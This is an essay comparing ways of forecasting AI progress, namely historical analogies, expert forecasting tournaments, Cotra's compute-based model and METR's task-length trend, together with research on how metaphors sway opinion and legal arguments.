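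Other experts listed similar past conflicts, rated how similar each was to the new one, and matched each past outcome to one of the new conflict's possible outcomes. An administrator then derived the forecast from the ratings. These forecasts were right 46% of the time, and 60% of the time when the expert could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Letting experts collaborate did not make the forecasts more accurate.

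This is decent evidence that people predict better with a disciplined analogy than by guessing. The jump from 46% to 60% is harder to interpret, because nobody assigned experts at random to have relevant experience, and those who had it may have been better forecasters anyway. Strikes and takeovers also happen often enough that some people have lived through several, whereas nobody has direct experience of machines more capable than people. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a diplomat who had negotiated two arms treaties and had to predict whether a third would hold.

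Experts' confidence did not predict their accuracy either. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* describes related work in which 68 high-confidence forecasts were right 28% of the time and 35 low-confidence ones 41% of the time. It also reports that role-playing, a rival technique in which people act out the conflict as the parties involved, cut errors by 47% in an earlier study by Green. That would raise accuracy from 32% to about 64%, roughly level with the best analogies. Role-playing is closer to an explanatory model because it recreates the parties' incentives and the outcome follows from them.

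### Munich, Korea and Dien Bien Phu

Governments seldom follow Green and Armstrong's procedure. The best-studied example is the American decision to fight in Vietnam. In *Analogies at War* (1992), Khong drew on interviews and declassified documents and concluded that officials used analogies to reach their decisions as well as to defend them. The three most important were Munich, Korea and Dien Bien Phu.

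At Munich in 1938, the British prime minister let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and war came anyway. President Lyndon Johnson wrote in a note to himself about Vietnam: "To give in = another Munich." Senator Mike Mansfield, an old friend, repeatedly told him it was not. *Beware of Munich* (Khong, 2021) explains the analogy's appeal. A leader can use it to judge how high the stakes are, which side is in the right, what to do and whether it will work. The prediction that it will work is a guess, since nobody knows whether firmness in 1938 would have stopped Hitler.

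The comparison with Korea supported a limited war. American troops had saved South Korea, but China entered the war when they neared its border. On Khong's account, this helps explain why Johnson sent troops but rejected heavier bombing that might have provoked China again. The comparison with Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces destroyed a French garrison in 1954, supported staying out, and it had the least influence.

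Khong writes that specialists have generally found that historical analogies mislead policymakers, who notice a striking similarity and overlook the differences. That is probably right about Vietnam, but the general claim may be overstated because historians write more about disasters. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Robert Kennedy compared a surprise air strike on Cuba to Pearl Harbor, and the comparison helped steer his brother's government toward a blockade, which worked.

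### Listing likenesses and differences

Two Harvard professors, Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, taught officials to use history more carefully. According to Kritik Bakis' *Are America and China Condemned to Repeat History?*, May argued in 1973 that an analogy should serve "to point out criteria for a choice" but leave the choice itself open. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), he and Neustadt asked officials to sort what they believed into what was known, unclear and presumed, and then to list the similarities and differences between the old case and the new one.

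An official might want an atomic energy agency for AI. The largest AI models are known to need thousands of chips to train, but it is unclear how many chips a given dangerous ability will need in three years. The official also presumes that rival governments would admit inspectors. The situation resembles 1946 in the rivalry between great powers, among other things, but differs in areas such as private ownership and the falling cost of the ingredients. These points don't settle whether to set up the agency, but they show that the official should first find out how many chips dangerous abilities will need.

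Listing the differences between two cases can mislead. In a June 1965 memo, McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, considered whether France's defeat in Vietnam was a useful analogy. He concluded that it was not, citing differences such as France's position as a colonial power and its political divisions at home. The differences were real, but the United States lost too. A list of differences helps only if somebody can say which of them caused the earlier result, and that takes an explanatory model, even a rough one.

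### The 2022 forecasting tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the 169 participants as either experts in the relevant fields or superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known.

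Both groups badly underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

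If we treat the four outcomes as independent, the experts' forecasts gave the combined result about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters' forecasts did. The real difference in skill is much smaller, because a single misjudgment about language models could spoil all four answers. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. "New technology" is therefore a poor reference class, because some technologies exceed expectations and others fall short.

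Individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it did not clearly beat trend extrapolation. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit both rules, but predicting no change would have done very badly on the AI benchmarks.

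### Cotra's compute-based timeline

The best-known forecast from an explanatory model of AI is older than the tournament. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to predict when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her calculation had three main parts:

1. How much compute the training would take with the methods of 2020. Cotra estimated this from biology, using figures that ranged from the computation in one human childhood to all the computation in evolution.
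2. How quickly better algorithms would reduce that amount.
3. How much compute the biggest spender could buy each year, given falling prices and growing budgets.

Cotra's forecast date is the first year in which a developer could afford enough computation to meet the training requirement, after algorithmic progress has reduced it. Her median was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, and events since then suggest that even this is too late.

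One reason is that Cotra had assumed better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years, while Epoch AI later estimated a halving time of about eight months for language models. Over ten years, halving every two and a half years cuts the compute required 16-fold, and halving every eight months cuts it about 33,000-fold. Epoch AI measured text prediction, which is not the same as transformative ability, but a gap this large still matters. Someone whose forecast was too slow because they compared AI to electricity would have no such number to correct.

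The first part of the calculation was much shakier. The childhood and evolution estimates differ by a factor of about 10<sup>17</sup>, and both assume that a brain's computation indicates how much a machine will need. The model therefore contained an analogy, and Cotra had to weight its different versions by judgment.

### METR's task-length trend

METR's forecast makes fewer assumptions. Its researchers time skilled people on software tasks, then see which tasks an AI agent completes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation, which fits a curve relating the chance of success *P* to the time *t* that a person needs. In symbols,

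logit *P* = *β*(log *h* − log *t*),

where *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the agent succeeds half the time, and *h* is its 50% time horizon. This is a measure of difficulty. An agent with a horizon of two hours may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

In March 2025, METR reported that the length of tasks the best AI models could complete about half the time, measured by how long the tasks take people, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's revised analysis, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), kept that figure for the whole period but showed faster progress since 2024. Forecasters using the trend therefore had to choose between extending the rate since 2019 and the faster rate since 2024.

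In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the horizon that the leading model would reach by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then led with about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by year-end, but Cotra set her median at 24 in case the recent speed-up was real, and her 80th percentile at about 40. A month later, Claude Opus 4.6 came out with a horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, published on Planned Obsolescence, she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours.

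In November METR published a new version of the chart with longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra had reached about 40 hours, a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. If those figures hold, Cotra's January median was too low and her February guess too high, although the tasks had changed in between. A five-hour horizon grows to 16 hours in a year if it doubles every seven months, and to 40 if it doubles every four. Extrapolating the trend therefore worked well only for forecasters who based it on a period when the doubling time was close to four months.

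An explanatory model did less well here. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an essay from early 2026, tied the faster pace to reinforcement learning and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending. A doubling time of 3.6 months still means tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not arrived by November, though the prediction allows until the end of 2027.

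### What the trend measures

The rate of growth is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Such an error is possible because, in the January version of the task set, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest.

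Equal steps on the chart also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

The larger doubt is whether software tests predict ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's chart with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own research. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid takeover by AI, was off by a factor of more than 100 at both companies. Naam's title goes too far, since the chart could still be right about the tasks it covers.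 But using it to predict what AI will do in a workplace also requires an argument that results on those tasks carry over.

METR has started to look for one. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks that call for judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI and that METR's staff, who scored the tests, considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

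### Whether the comparison is fair

Trends, explanatory models and analogies were hardly tested against each other, so this evidence does not establish that trends predict best, explanatory models second best and analogies worst. The tournament's questions dated from 2022, METR's chart has been tested against less than two years of new data, and Cotra's 2020 forecast concerned an event that has not happened. Superforecasters often start from base rates, but the Institute's review does not break accuracy down by how people reasoned, so it does not show whether that habit caused their errors on AI. METR's trend is also famous partly because it held, while trends that soon break get less attention.

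Most analogies for AI have never been tested as forecasts, because people who compare AI with nuclear weapons or Linux seldom attach a date and a probability to what they expect. Green and Armstrong showed that this fault in how people use analogies can be corrected.

Extending a measured trend has the best record for forecasts of the next year or so on tasks with checkable answers. An explanatory model is more useful for judging when the trend might change, as Cotra (2026) shows in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra starts from METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Better algorithms are only one source of that progress, so Cotra estimates that they must be arriving two to three times as fast as before. If finding them depends equally on labor *L* and compute for experiments *K*, with output proportional to √(*LK*), then going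 *g* times as fast with *K* unchanged takes *g*<sup>2</sup> times the labor, or four to nine times. Cotra settles on about ten times the labor after allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI speeds up their work by a factor of about 12, which is some support for the calculation, but people are bad at judging their own speed-up. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Cotra writes that if the acceleration leads to further acceleration, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Readers can check that prediction in November 2027 and, if it was wrong, ask which assumption failed.

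Forecasts of catastrophe are even harder to assess. In the tournament, people's short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with how likely they thought a disaster was by 2100, so the record gives little reason to trust either the optimists or the pessimists more. The next large set of questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

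### Whether comparisons change people's minds

An analogy that predicts badly could still shape policy if it persuades people. In 2011 the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky had people read a short report about rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Some read that crime was a beast ravaging the city, others that it was a virus. In one version of the experiment, 71% of those who read about a beast proposed tougher enforcement, compared with 54% of those who read about a virus. In another version, only about 3% of participants thought the metaphor had influenced them. Most credited the crime statistics, which were the same for everyone.

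Gerard Steen and two colleagues tried to reproduce the effect in 2014. They added a version with no metaphor and asked people for their preferences both before and after reading. In four experiments, they found that the metaphor made no difference. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that the old materials were no longer suitable because public opinion on crime had shifted since their first studies. They found the effect again with updated materials. A single metaphor probably has a small effect that depends on the wording of the question. Even in the original study, as LawAI notes, most people who read about a virus still favored law and order.

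Experiments on metaphors for AI have mostly been about products. In 2020, Pranav Khadpe and colleagues had 260 people plan a trip with a chatbot that was secretly a human. Participants saw descriptions suggesting different levels of competence, and those who expected less rated the same service more highly. The 2025 survey *From tools to thieves* found that people's metaphors for AI predicted how much they trusted it, but the researchers did not assign the metaphors, so trust may have influenced which ones people chose. Neither study shows how comparing AI to nuclear weapons affects voters' views on open weights.

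Comparisons have a more direct effect in court, because judges extend old rules to new cases by analogy. LawAI describes lawsuits in which artists called image generators "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of their work. The other side compared training to an art inspector's taking every possible measurement of a painting without taking the painting itself. Which comparison a judge accepts may determine whether the judge treats the case as one about copying.
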